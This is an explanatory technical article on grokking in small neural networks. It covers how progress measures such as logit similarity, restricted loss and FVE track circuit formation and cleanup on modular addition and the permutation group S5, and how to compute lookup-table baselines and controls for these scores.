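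Restricted loss barely shows this step. A network that had learned only the sign could give each of the 60 answers with the right sign a probability of 1/60, for a loss of 4.1, compared with 4.8 for guessing among all 120. That difference is hard to see on a plot where the loss later falls below one millionth. Chughtai and colleagues calculated restricted loss for each representation separately and confirmed that the sign can't solve the task alone. Logit similarity detects the sign straight away because it doesn't depend on whether a component is useful.

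The similarity of the standard representation rises at about epoch 50,000, about 37,000 epochs before test loss starts to drop. Test loss stays flat in between, even though the logits already contain a component that would be enough to identify every correct answer. Excluded loss rises during circuit formation, as it does in modular addition, and restricted loss has started to fall by the end of that phase.

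Other measurements support the timing given for the standard representation. At every checkpoint, Chughtai and colleagues calculated how much of the embeddings, neurons and output weights each representation explains. Each representation appears in all three at about the same time, and the researchers describe its appearance as sudden. If the logit similarity had risen by coincidence, we would have no reason to expect the inner layers to change at the same time.

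Chughtai and colleagues also divided test loss by restricted loss. Restricted loss is measured on a partly cleaned-up copy of the network, so the ratio is large when the general mechanism is further along than the cleanup. The ratio first rises during memorisation, but only because test loss gets worse while restricted loss stays the same. It falls sharply during cleanup, as the network itself removes what the calculation had been removing artificially. At the very end of training, restricted loss rises again slightly. They attribute this to weight decay, which makes the weights smaller but performance slightly worse.

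### A different way of restricting the network

The two studies calculate restricted and excluded loss differently. Nanda and colleagues filter the logits, while Chughtai and colleagues filter the hidden layer and then use the output weights to compute logits from what is left. For restricted loss, Chughtai and colleagues keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that correspond to ρ(ab) in the key representations. In the main network, these parts have 17 dimensions, one for the sign representation and 16 for the entries of the four-by-four standard matrices.

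This relies on their stated assumption that memorisation favours no particular dimensions of the hidden layer. That assumption plays the same role as the one that memorisation is spread thinly over the frequencies. If memorisation did favour those 17 dimensions, restricted loss would keep the memorised answers and excluded loss would remove them.

The effect of filtering on the loss depends on where the filter is applied. On S₅, filtering the hidden layer lowers the final loss from about 10⁻⁵ to 2·10⁻⁷, on average over four networks. On addition modulo 113, it raised the final loss in three of the four networks of the same kind that Chughtai and colleagues trained, from at most 3·10⁻⁵ to between 0.008 and 0.01. In transformers on the same task, the average rose from 3·10⁻⁷ to 0.02. These losses are still far below the 4.7 of a uniform guess, so the part that remains can solve the task. But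 when Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the logits of their transformer, the loss fell by 70%. For modular addition at least, filtering the hidden layer therefore does more than remove noise, and a restricted loss that levels off at 0.01 doesn't mean that the circuit is unfinished.

### Averages over 50 networks

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the logit similarities at each epoch. The average for the sign representation rises early, as in the main network. The standard representation is also common and appears later. The product of the two, called standard-sign, has four dimensions like standard but appears less often. The two five-dimensional representations are about as rare as standard-sign, and none of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks ended up with two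 key representations, typically sign and standard, and some had more.

It is surprising that the networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. Wrong answers that differ from the right one by a single swap score 2 under standard but −2 under standard-sign. The best wrong answers under standard-sign score 1, so the right answer leads by 3 instead of 2. Chughtai and colleagues point out that standard-sign performs better for the same total weight size. If weight decay alone determined which representation the networks learn, standard-sign should be the more common one.

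Networks usually learn lower-dimensional representations first, but the order varies. One network trained on A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, learned a five-dimensional representation before either of the three-dimensional ones. A researcher who has analysed one network therefore can't assume that another will learn the same components, or learn them in the same order.

The averaged curves are good evidence that the sign comes first and that standard is common, but poor evidence of how fast any single network learns them. An average similarity of 0.4 could mean that every network has reached 0.4, or that half are at 0.8 and the rest at 0. If each network's similarity jumps at a different epoch, the average over 50 networks rises gradually.

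An early rise in similarity also doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, and some of the smaller networks never generalised. These networks still learned the sign early on, so their similarity rose at first, as it did in the networks that generalised.

### A run with two drops

In another of the S₅ runs, test loss drops twice, and the logit similarities help to explain what happened each time.

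Chughtai and colleagues interpret the first drop in test loss as ordinary grokking. In their account, the standard representation is in place and the loss falls as the network loses its memorised answers. The loss then levels off. Around epoch 100,000, the similarity of one of the five-dimensional representations rises, and test loss drops again as cleanup continues.

Adding a representation helps a network that can already solve the task because it increases the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. With equal weights, the sign and standard representations together give the right answer a lead of 3. The character of a five-dimensional representation adds 5 to the right answer and at most 1 to any wrong one. S₅ has two such representations, and adding either with the same weight raises the lead to 8. The larger lead can greatly lower the loss without changing any of the answers, but the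 network needs more weights to hold 25 more matrix entries for each group element.

This run best illustrates what logit similarity adds to the other curves. Restricted loss combines all the key representations into one number, so it can fall without showing which one is responsible. The similarities link the second drop to a particular component. This doesn't establish that the component caused the drop, but it suggests removing that component to find out.

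### How these results look in 2026

Recent work treats both studies as the starting point for the field. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) credits Nanda and colleagues with the first mechanistic account of grokking and describes the S₅ study as extending it to groups in general. Barez and colleagues call grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, but add that nearly all evidence for such early signs is still retrospective.

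Later work has kept the division into phases, with some changes. He et al. track their own set of measures in two-layer networks. Their first phase is also memorisation, during which the weights grow rapidly, and they describe the phases that follow as two stages of generalisation.

Mehendale and Chopra saw the same variation in timing across more runs. They trained 30 transformers of the same design as the 2023 network on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. All of them fitted their training pairs within 250 steps, but test accuracy reached 95% anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. As in the five networks from 2023, nearly all of the variation came after memorisation.

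Mehendale and Chopra's results also support the idea of a cleanup. They measured the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. In the matrix that feeds the neurons, effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether accuracy reached that level early or late in the run. Around the same transition, the number of directions per matrix needed to keep the logits within 10% of their original values fell from 27–53 to 8–13. They consider this consistent with the removal of memorised answers. It also fits the 2023 timetable, in which cleanup continues until epoch 14,000, well after test accuracy has started to rise.

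The long lead does not appear on every task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* adapts restricted loss to a parity task. In one run, training accuracy reached 100% at epoch 375, and test accuracy reached 95% only around epoch 9,600. But restricted loss starts to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss does. The plateau is about as long as in modular addition, but restricted loss shows no progress toward the rule for nearly all of it.

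## Why can agreement rise smoothly while test accuracy jumps?

Agreement depends on all the logits, so it changes a little whenever they do, while accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. An answer is equally wrong whether the wrong logit leads by 10 or by 0.01. A network's logits can therefore get steadily closer to the predicted ones for a long time before any of its answers change.

Memorised answers make the delay longer because they also contribute to the logits on held-out pairs, where they are usually wrong. The algorithm has to outweigh them before the network's answer changes.

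### Two ways to raise the agreement

The centred logits are the sum of a fitted part and a residual, so the FVE can rise in two ways. If F is the sum of the squares of the fitted part and R that of the residual,

FVE = F / (F + R)

F grows when the network builds the algorithm (circuit formation), and R shrinks when the network removes memorised answers (cleanup). These phases can't be distinguished from a single agreement curve.

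Agreement can rise even while the algorithm's contribution to the logits is falling. This happens when the fitted part and the residual both shrink but the residual shrinks faster. Plotting the size of the fitted part, the size of the residual and their ratio as three separate curves reveals these cases.

This seems to happen in practice. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* follows one randomly chosen transformer learning addition modulo 113. The researchers fitted all 56 cosines, treated the residual as memorisation, and tracked how much each part added to the correct answer's logit. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Both contributions then grew until about step 1,500, even though the weights were shrinking. Test loss started to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

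After step 4,000, however, the algorithm's contribution to the right answer's logit shrank and the contribution from memorisation was already near zero, yet test loss kept falling. The researchers think the network was still removing memorised logits that favoured wrong answers on held-out pairs. A curve for the right answer's logit can't show this, but the size of the residual over all answers would.

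The residual is only a rough measure of memorisation, since it also includes regular errors such as the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

### An example with modulus 5

As an invented example, suppose a network adds a and b modulo 5, and its algorithm uses one frequency with weight s. On every held-out pair, memorisation adds 1 to the logit of one wrong answer, and this happens to each of the four wrong answers equally often. The logit for answer c is then s·cos(2π(a+b−c)/5), plus 1 if c is the wrong answer that memorisation raises.

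The cosine is 1 for the right answer, 0.309 for the two answers that are off by one, and −0.809 for the two that are off by two. The right answer therefore has a logit of s. Wrong answers without the bonus have lower logits, so only the answer with the bonus can exceed s.

- If that answer is off by two, its logit is 1 − 0.809s. The right answer wins when 1.809s is greater than 1, so when s is above about 0.55.
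- If it is off by one, its logit is 1 + 0.309s. The right answer wins when 0.691s is greater than 1, so when s is above about 1.45.

Each case covers half of the pairs. Accuracy is 0% when s is below 0.55, 50% between 0.55 and 1.45, and 100% above 1.45.

The logit similarity takes three sums over the five answers. The squares of the cosines add up to 2.5. After centring, the bonus is 0.8 on one answer and −0.2 on the other four, so its squares add up to 0.8. The product of the bonus and the cosine adds up to −0.25 on average, because the bonus always goes to a wrong answer and the cosines of the wrong answers average −0.25. Pooled over all pairs, the similarity is

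(2.5s − 0.25) / √(2.5 × (2.5s² − 0.5s + 0.8))

For s = 1, this is 2.25 / √7, or about 0.85.

When s grows and the bonus stays at 1, the residual doesn't change, so the whole rise in similarity comes from formation. Cleanup can produce exactly the same rise if s stays at 1 and the bonus shrinks, because similarity and accuracy depend only on the ratio of s to the bonus.

| Similarity | Accuracy | Formation: s, with a bonus of 1 | Test loss | Cleanup: bonus, with s = 1 | Test loss |
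|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0% | 0.25 | 1.65 | 4 | 2.89 |
| 0.58 | 0% | 0.5 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 1 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 0.93 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The similarity rises throughout, but accuracy changes at only two points, where the similarity is about 0.63 and 0.92. The two versions have the same similarity and accuracy in every row and differ only in loss.

Accuracy rises in two steps here because the pairs have only two thresholds. In a network with modulus 113, each of the roughly 8,900 held-out pairs can have its own threshold. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. If the algorithm only gets stronger and each pair switches from wrong to right once, test accuracy is the share of pairs whose threshold the algorithm has passed. Accuracy rises abruptly if most of the thresholds are close together.

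They illustrate this with thresholds that follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution. If the distribution's scale is 5% of the average threshold, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while the algorithm's strength grows from 0.89 to 1.11 times that average. However, their theory uses a single threshold for all pairs to predict when a network will generalise. The claim that the real thresholds are close together is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly.

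Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured a similar contrast in 20 networks with modulus 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the share of variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

### Test loss falls sharply too

In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, test loss also drops suddenly. If the jump in accuracy came only from scoring each answer as right or wrong, we would expect test loss to fall gradually.

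Some of this drop comes from the shape of the loss function. The loss roughly equals the wrong answer's lead while that answer is well ahead, then shrinks exponentially as the right answer's lead grows. With only one wrong answer, as the right answer's lead rises from −8 to 8 in steps of 4, the loss falls from 8.0 to 4.0, 0.69, 0.018 and 0.0003. On a logarithmic axis, this steady improvement looks like a plateau followed by a steep fall.

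Before test loss drops, something in the logits other than the algorithm must be favouring wrong answers. However weak the algorithm is, it gives the right answer the highest logit, so on its own it can't do worse than a uniform guess. Yet during memorisation, test loss rises from roughly the level of a uniform guess to well above it, which the shape of the loss function can't explain. Removing everything except the key frequencies improves accuracy at the same checkpoints, which is direct evidence of this interference.

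Interference can account for the whole jump. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove this for a network they constructed, with a prime modulus of at least 101 and just under half of the pairs used for training. Some of its neurons give every training pair the right answer by a small margin. Others respond only to held-out pairs and favour wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks this second group until the first outweighs it, and held-out accuracy goes from 0% to 100%. In the idealised run that the proof starts from, the neurons that do the addition don't change.

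The share of hidden variation that depends on a + b still rises by almost 10 percentage points, mainly because weight decay shrinks other neurons that have no effect on the answers. A measure of agreement can therefore rise and accuracy can jump without the algorithm getting stronger. The proof requires specially chosen starting weights and doesn't show that ordinary training ever reaches such a state.

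### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

The network already fits its training pairs, so it isn't obvious why the balance between the algorithm and memorisation should shift. The best-known explanation, from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, is circuit efficiency. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and it is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

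Both the memorising circuit and the general one can fit the training pairs. Larger logits lower the loss further, but weight decay penalises the larger weights they require. If the general circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same logits, training can reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly, since otherwise test accuracy would not lag behind training accuracy.

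The researchers tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, whose strengths were trainable. When the general table needed smaller weights than the memorised one to produce the same logits, but was slower to learn, test loss fell after a delay. When they made the general table need larger weights instead, test loss never fell. When they made both tables equally fast to learn, test loss fell immediately.

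The account also predicts a critical number of training pairs above which the general circuit is more efficient than memorisation, because memorisation becomes less efficient with each added pair while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. To test this, the researchers trained networks on all pairs and then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

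Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy should settle somewhere in the middle. This was rare. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way. One reason the researchers give is that accuracy changes sharply with the ratio between the two circuits' outputs. In their ungrokking runs, this ratio varied smoothly with the number of training pairs, over six orders of magnitude. So in real networks too, a smooth change in the balance of the logits can produce an abrupt change in accuracy.

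Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked with weight decay or dropout but not without regularisation. An ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, did not produce grokking at any of the three strengths they tried. They suggest that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas Fourier multiplication needs many. The comparison with weight decay isn't entirely fair, because the optimiser rescaled the ℓ1 penalty along with the gradient of the loss but applied weight decay directly to the weights.

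One of their results is harder to reconcile with the efficiency account. With modulus 53, their networks didn't generalise with a weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues think that a small table can be memorised with such small weights that stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general solution. According to the efficiency account, the strength of weight decay should affect only how long the switch takes. The networks with weaker decay might have generalised eventually, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

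The account also can't explain the grokking that Power and colleagues saw without weight decay. Its proponents call this its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

### How weight decay sets the delay

The efficiency account explains which circuit wins but not how long the switch takes. Pracher and colleagues derive the timing for networks trained with a squared-error loss. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the network's outputs. Let Λ be this strength for one wave that the task requires, and λ the weight decay, rescaled to match the loss. Shortly after the network has fitted its training pairs, the fraction of that wave still missing from its outputs is

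2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

If Λ is 98 times λ, 2% of the wave is missing, compared with half if Λ is only twice λ. Weight decay therefore leaves a small error even when every training answer is right, and most of that error is in the waves that the network represents poorly. Under the theory's assumptions, this error makes Λ grow, which reduces the error.

Λ grows slowly because weight decay drives its growth, at a speed proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Halving either one therefore roughly doubles the delay. Pracher and colleagues found that the delays followed this rule in a grid of 84 × 90 simple networks trained on addition modulo 23 with different settings. The delays in transformers followed it too, even though the theory doesn't strictly apply to them. With too much weight decay, Λ stops growing before the network can generalise, and with even more, the network can't fit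 its training pairs.

Pracher and colleagues point out that some linear models have the same delay although their features never change, so the timing doesn't show that the network is gradually learning the algorithm. Their direct measurements of the kernel in a network with modulus 97 are better evidence. The kernel's wave-like structure kept getting clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

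### How frequencies compete

He and colleagues studied why a network ends up with clean waves in the first place. In their two-layer networks, each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. Let α be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D how far their phases are from lining up. While the weights are small, for modulus p,

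dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D
dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

Each frequency's growth depends on its own current size, so small initial advantages become large ones. For example, suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α² = 2β² for both, and one starts 10% stronger. In these equations, the stronger one grows without limit by the time the weaker one has reached only 11 times its original size. Real weights level off, but the calculation shows why one frequency usually comes to dominate each neuron. It also shows that the algorithm itself can grow abruptly, so agreement doesn't have to rise smoothly. The equations describe early training on the complete table, before there is any memorisation to overcome.

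When He and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs, the networks grokked. Test accuracy was already around 70% at the end of memorisation, because these networks treat (3, 9) and (9, 3) as the same input and had often seen the held-out pairs with the numbers swapped. Test loss then fell sharply as the leading frequencies grew and weight decay removed the others. After about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force, and the remaining cleanup was very slow.

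Circuit formation and cleanup overlapped during the sharp fall in test loss. The weights were still growing overall, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' main run they shrank throughout circuit formation. Total weight size is therefore not a reliable sign of which process is under way.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive similar equations from the statistics of the training pairs and include weight decay. If a frequency has the same strength x in both sets of input weights and in the output weights, and its phases line up, their equations reduce to

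dx/dt = Cx² − λx

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay. The frequency grows only if x is greater than λ/C, and otherwise it dies out. Weight decay thus acts as a filter that removes most frequencies and lets a few strong ones through.

They also trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples. A network can learn random labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on those examples directly measures memorisation.

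| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Almost all memorised | Almost 100% accuracy |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalises well |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network generalised almost perfectly while still having nearly all of the random labels memorised. A network can therefore reach high test accuracy without forgetting what it has memorised, as long as the memorised answers don't interfere much on other pairs. A residual calculated on all pairs could stay large in such a network, so plotting the residual on held-out pairs separately is useful.

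## What would a network score if it did not use the algorithm?

A network that has only memorised its training pairs still gets some agreement, so an agreement score is evidence for the algorithm only if it is higher than that network's score. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra give this baseline exactly.

### Right answers contain every frequency

Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 1 on every input pair and gives every wrong answer a logit of 0. Centring turns these into 1 − 1/P for the right answer and −1/P for the others, where P is the modulus. This pattern, called a centred one-hot answer, is also a sum of cosines:

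centred one-hot answer = (2/P) · Σ cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where the sum runs over all (P−1)/2 frequencies.

For a wrong answer, the angles w_k(a+b−c) are evenly spaced around the circle as k runs from 0 to P − 1, so their cosines add up to zero. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the rest add up to −1. These come in equal pairs, because k and P − k give the same cosine, so taking one from each pair gives a sum of −1/2. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the sum is (P−1)/2. Multiplying both sums by 2/P gives −1/P for a wrong answer and 1 − 1/P for the right one. With modulus 7, for example, the cosines for the three frequencies add up to 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong answer, and multiplying by 2/7 gives 6/7 and −1/7.

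If the fit may use all the frequencies, any network that answers every pair correctly, with the same lead over every wrong answer, therefore has an FVE of 100%, whether it rotates angles or looks the answers up in a table. The hypothesis can fail this test only because it also requires a few frequencies to be enough. A perfect lookup table for modulus 113 has 1/56 of its variance at each frequency, so five frequencies would explain 8.9% of it. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, five frequencies explained 95%.

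A network can also add by rotation using every frequency, as He and colleagues found with modulus 23. Their formula for an idealised network of this kind includes the false peaks at 2a and 2b, and it implies that all the frequencies together explain exactly two thirds of the variance for any odd modulus. With all frequencies allowed, this network would therefore score lower than a lookup table, which uses no rotation but would score 100%.

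The number of frequencies a network uses seems to depend on its design. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that more frequencies survive training when the embedding is larger. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that their architecture, which passes the inputs through an embedding and then a linear layer, may favour a small number of representations. The networks of He and colleagues that used all 11 frequencies had no separate embedding.

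### The score of a pure lookup table

Now suppose the network has memorised a fraction f of the pairs and knows nothing else. On those pairs the right answer has a logit of m and the others have 0. On all other pairs every logit is 0. The three sums in the formula for logit similarity are then

Σ l·p = m·f·P²
Σ l² = m²·f·P²·(1 − 1/P)
Σ p² = P²·P/2

and the similarity with any single frequency is

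s = √(2f/(P−1)).

The height m cancels, and it doesn't matter which pairs the network has memorised. Squaring the similarity gives an FVE of 2f/(P−1) for each frequency and f for all frequencies together. With P = 113 and f = 0.3, the similarity is 0.073 for each frequency, and the FVE is 0.027 for five frequencies and 0.3 for all 56. The FVE fitted with all 56 frequencies could therefore rise to 0.3 during memorisation even if the network made no progress towards the algorithm.

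The same calculation works for S₅. The centred one-hot answer is (1/120)·Σ d·χ(abc⁻¹), where the sum is over the six non-trivial irreducible representations and d is the dimension of each. A lookup table has a similarity of d·√(f/119) with each representation.

In practice, memorising networks often give confident wrong answers on held-out pairs. If the network raises the logit of one random wrong answer by m on every held-out pair, its scores are lower than if it favoured no answer on those pairs, because these errors add to the size of the logits but hardly match the prediction.

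| Calculated score | Silent on held-out pairs | Confidently wrong on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus 113, f = 0.3: similarity with one frequency | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| Modulus 113, f = 0.3: FVE of five frequencies | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Modulus 113, f = 0.3: FVE of all 56 frequencies | 30% | 8.6% |
| S₅, f = 0.4: similarity with sign | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| S₅, f = 0.4: similarity with standard | 0.23 | 0.14 |
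| S₅, f = 0.4: similarity with the six-dimensional representation | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Both columns assume that the network is equally confident about every pair it has memorised. Unequal confidence lowers the scores further. He et al. observed strongly unequal confidence early in training. Their network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as (3, 9) and (9, 3), while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero.

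Chughtai and colleagues call a representation "key" if its similarity is above 0.005. That cut-off is reasonable for ruling out pure noise, since independent random logits on S₅ would typically score within about 0.001 of zero. But a lookup table would score 7 to 70 times the cut-off on all six representations.

This doesn't undermine the result for their main network, where every representation except sign and standard scored zero. The zeros are strong evidence against a lookup table, which would match the six-dimensional representation best. A similarity below 0.005 with that representation means that any lookup table of either kind left in the final logits makes up less than 0.1% of their total sum of squares. The unexplained 15% of the variance must come from something else. Chughtai and colleagues think it comes from the neurons, which can only approximate the matrix multiplication and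 leave other terms behind.

Memorisation also can't easily explain why the sign representation appears in that network so long before the standard one, because a lookup table would raise the standard representation four times as much as the sign one.

### Published scores next to the baseline

A perfect lookup table, with f = 1, is the natural comparison for a finished network because both answer nearly every pair correctly. For modulus 113, the table's FVE is the number of key frequencies divided by 56. For S₅ and A₅, it is the sum of d² over the key representations, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of elements in the group. The measured values come from Nanda and colleagues and from Chughtai and colleagues.

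| Network | Key components | Measured FVE | Perfect lookup table (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 113, main transformer | 5 frequencies | 95% | 9% |
| Modulus 113, transformer trained on 80% of pairs | 2 frequencies | 64% | 4% |
| Modulus 113, network with one hidden layer | 15 frequencies | 93% | 27% |
| S₅, main network | Sign, standard | 85% | 14% |
| S₅, different starting weights | Sign, standard, standard-sign, one five-dimensional | 39% | 49% |
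| A₅, one of four networks with one hidden layer | All four non-trivial representations | 46% | 100% |

For modular addition, even the lowest measured score is far above the baseline. On the other two groups, some networks score below it, but this doesn't make them lookup tables. For example, the S₅ network with an FVE of 39% has no measurable similarity with the six-dimensional representation, which would account for 30% of a perfect lookup table's variance. The missing representations are evidence for the algorithm, but the 39% on its own is not.

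In the A₅ network, every non-trivial representation counts as key, so the claim that a few are enough no longer applies. The same problem affects its inner layers. Chughtai and colleagues note that before training, each representation explains d²/n of an embedding's variance by chance. For the four non-trivial representations of A₅, this adds up to 59/60, or 98.3%, and the trained network's first embedding scored 99.1%. A higher cut-off for key representations would help, because a representation with a similarity of 0.01 adds only 0.01 percentage points to the measured FVE but can add more than 40 to the baseline.

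### Scoring held-out pairs

Leaving out the training pairs is the simplest way to remove memorised answers from the score. On held-out pairs, a lookup table that makes random confident errors has a similarity of about −0.001 with each frequency, compared with 0.039 on all pairs. A network that uses only the algorithm scores the same on held-out pairs as on all pairs. If the logits on held-out pairs are all nearly equal, the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so researchers should also report the size of the logits.

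This test can fail for networks that ignore the order of the inputs, like those of He and colleagues, because memorising a pair also gives the right answer for its mirror image. With a random split, a fraction f of the held-out pairs have a mirror image in the training set. A silent lookup table would then have an FVE of about f on held-out pairs too, so leaving out the training pairs would not help.

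Scoring only pairs whose mirror image is also held out avoids this problem. With modulus 23 and three quarters of the pairs used for training, this leaves about 37 of the 132 held-out pairs. With modulus 113 and a training share of 30%, it leaves about 6,300 of 8,900. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues also receive each number's position, so they aren't forced to treat mirror images alike, but they could learn to. On S₅ the problem mostly disappears, because ab and ba are usually different.

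### Scrambling the labels

A second control changes the prediction instead of the pairs. Give the answers 0 to 112 new labels at random, write π(c) for the new label of c, and replace the predicted logits with

cos(w_k(π(a+b) − π(c))).

The right answer still has the highest predicted logit, but the order of the wrong answers is now arbitrary. A silent lookup table gets exactly the same score as before, because only its right answers contribute to the match. But if a network's logits are five equally weighted cosines, the FVE of those five frequencies falls from 100% to about 1% on average. The difference between the two scores therefore comes from how the network ranks the wrong answers, the part of the prediction a lookup table can't match.

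The new labels have to be properly scrambled. Multiplying every label by 5 modulo 113 isn't enough, because it only turns frequency k into frequency 5k. A fit with all 56 frequencies would give the same score as before, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the algorithm. They can check for this by testing the shuffle on artificial logits built from the formula.

### Untrained and memorising networks

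Calculated baselines leave out the architecture's contribution to the score. An untrained network's logits aren't independent random numbers, because all pairs containing a given number share the same embedding of it, so the network's score can only be found by measuring it. Sivasankar (2026) found in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* that untrained networks scored several times higher than random noise on a measure of hidden units.

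A network that memorises and never generalises would be a closer comparison. Nanda and colleagues trained several. One had no weight decay, and others saw only 10% or 20% of the pairs and had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Their list of FVEs, however, includes only networks that generalised. Measuring the FVE of the memorising networks would show how much agreement memorisation produces in practice. The comparison would need to allow for the smaller training share in some of them, which lowers the lookup baseline.

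Even a network that fails on held-out pairs may contain part of the algorithm. Swaroop (2026, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*) trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97 and gave some of the training pairs wrong labels. With 30% wrong labels, accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then rebuilt each network, replacing the input weights with square waves and the output weights with cosines. Each neuron's waves were set by the strongest frequency in its input weights and by the phase of the strongest wave in each of its two sets of input weights and in its output weights. The rebuilt networks were right on 95.8% of held-out pairs.

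Applying the same procedure to random weights served as a check that the procedure doesn't create the accuracy by itself. But it does amplify weak patterns, because it gives every neuron in the rebuilt network the same strength, however faint the neuron's wave was in the original. It also needs little information to produce high accuracy. When Swaroop built networks from scratch with random input phases and set each neuron's output phase to the sum of its two input phases, 256 neurons reached 98.5%. So the result shows that many neurons in the failed networks had phases that roughly followed this rule, but not that the algorithm had much influence on those networks' logits.

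Rebuilding also gave substantial accuracy at the checkpoint where the networks first fitted 99% of their training examples, so a checkpoint taken just after memorisation is not a clean baseline either. If a memorising network scores above the lookup baseline, the excess could come from an early form of the algorithm, and subtracting the network's whole score would subtract that contribution too.

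### Choosing the frequencies with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies by taking a Fourier transform of the finished network's map from neurons to logits and keeping the frequencies with clearly non-zero coefficients. They then tracked those frequencies through the earlier checkpoints. Every curve in a plot of these coefficients over training has to end high, because the researchers chose the frequencies by their final coefficients.

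This kind of selection can make random changes look like a smooth rise. Suppose 56 quantities start at zero and move up or down at random, with no trend. If someone picks the five that end highest and plots their mean from the beginning, it rises, on average, in a straight line. The mean of all 56 stays near zero.

Selection can't explain the high final scores on the real curves. With five equal frequencies and an FVE of 95%, each similarity is about 0.44, roughly 500 times the typical size of noise. Selection could distort the early scores more because they are still low, and those scores are needed to tell whether agreement rises before test accuracy.

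Ding and colleagues found that frequencies that start out stronger in a network's embedding are more likely to survive training. They trained networks on modular addition and tracked the strength of every frequency in the embedding from the first step. Three to five frequencies survived, and the others shrank to almost nothing. Over 10 sets of starting embeddings, each used in 50 runs, the correlation between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived was 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time.

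A curve that follows only the winning frequencies therefore tends to start above the average for all frequencies, before the network has learned anything. Weight decay also weakened all the frequencies in the first few steps, and those that weakened less were more likely to survive, so a winning frequency's share of the total can grow while its strength falls.

A frequency's initial strength doesn't determine whether it survives. When Ding and colleagues set all but two frequencies close to zero, one of the others sometimes recovered. They also report that a simple classifier using initial strength and early growth predicted which frequencies survived with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret, because modulus 59 gives 29 frequencies, and predicting that none survive would be right for 83% to 90% of them.

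### Following every frequency

Nanda and colleagues suggest taking the largest of the 56 single-frequency excluded losses at each checkpoint, which avoids the hindsight. This maximum also has a low baseline, since removing one frequency from a silent lookup table with f = 0.3 reduces the right answer's lead by at most about 1%. A large rise in the maximum would be hard to explain by memorisation alone.

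The maximum can come from a different frequency at each checkpoint, so a smooth curve may join pieces of the curves of several frequencies that rose and fell. Nanda and colleagues did not publish these curves, so readers can't check how often the leading frequency changed. The maximum is also not very informative about networks that spread the computation over many frequencies. Removing any one of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss of the main transformer, but removing one of 15 may have little effect.

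Plotting the similarity of every frequency avoids both problems. If the network only memorises, all 56 curves should stay close together, at the height the lookup calculation gives. If the algorithm starts to form, a few curves should separate from the others. The median curve then estimates how much memorisation contributes at each checkpoint, without a second network. On S₅, a lookup table's curves would instead keep the ratio 1:4:4:5:5:6, set by the dimensions of the representations.

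Such a plot also shows components that never become key. The main transformer's embedding contains six strong frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five. A plot of only the five key frequencies leaves out the sixth.

If a single number is more convenient, researchers can choose the strongest frequencies at each checkpoint using only the training pairs, then score them on held-out pairs whose mirror images are also held out. That way, neither information from later in training nor the pairs used for scoring affect which frequencies are chosen.

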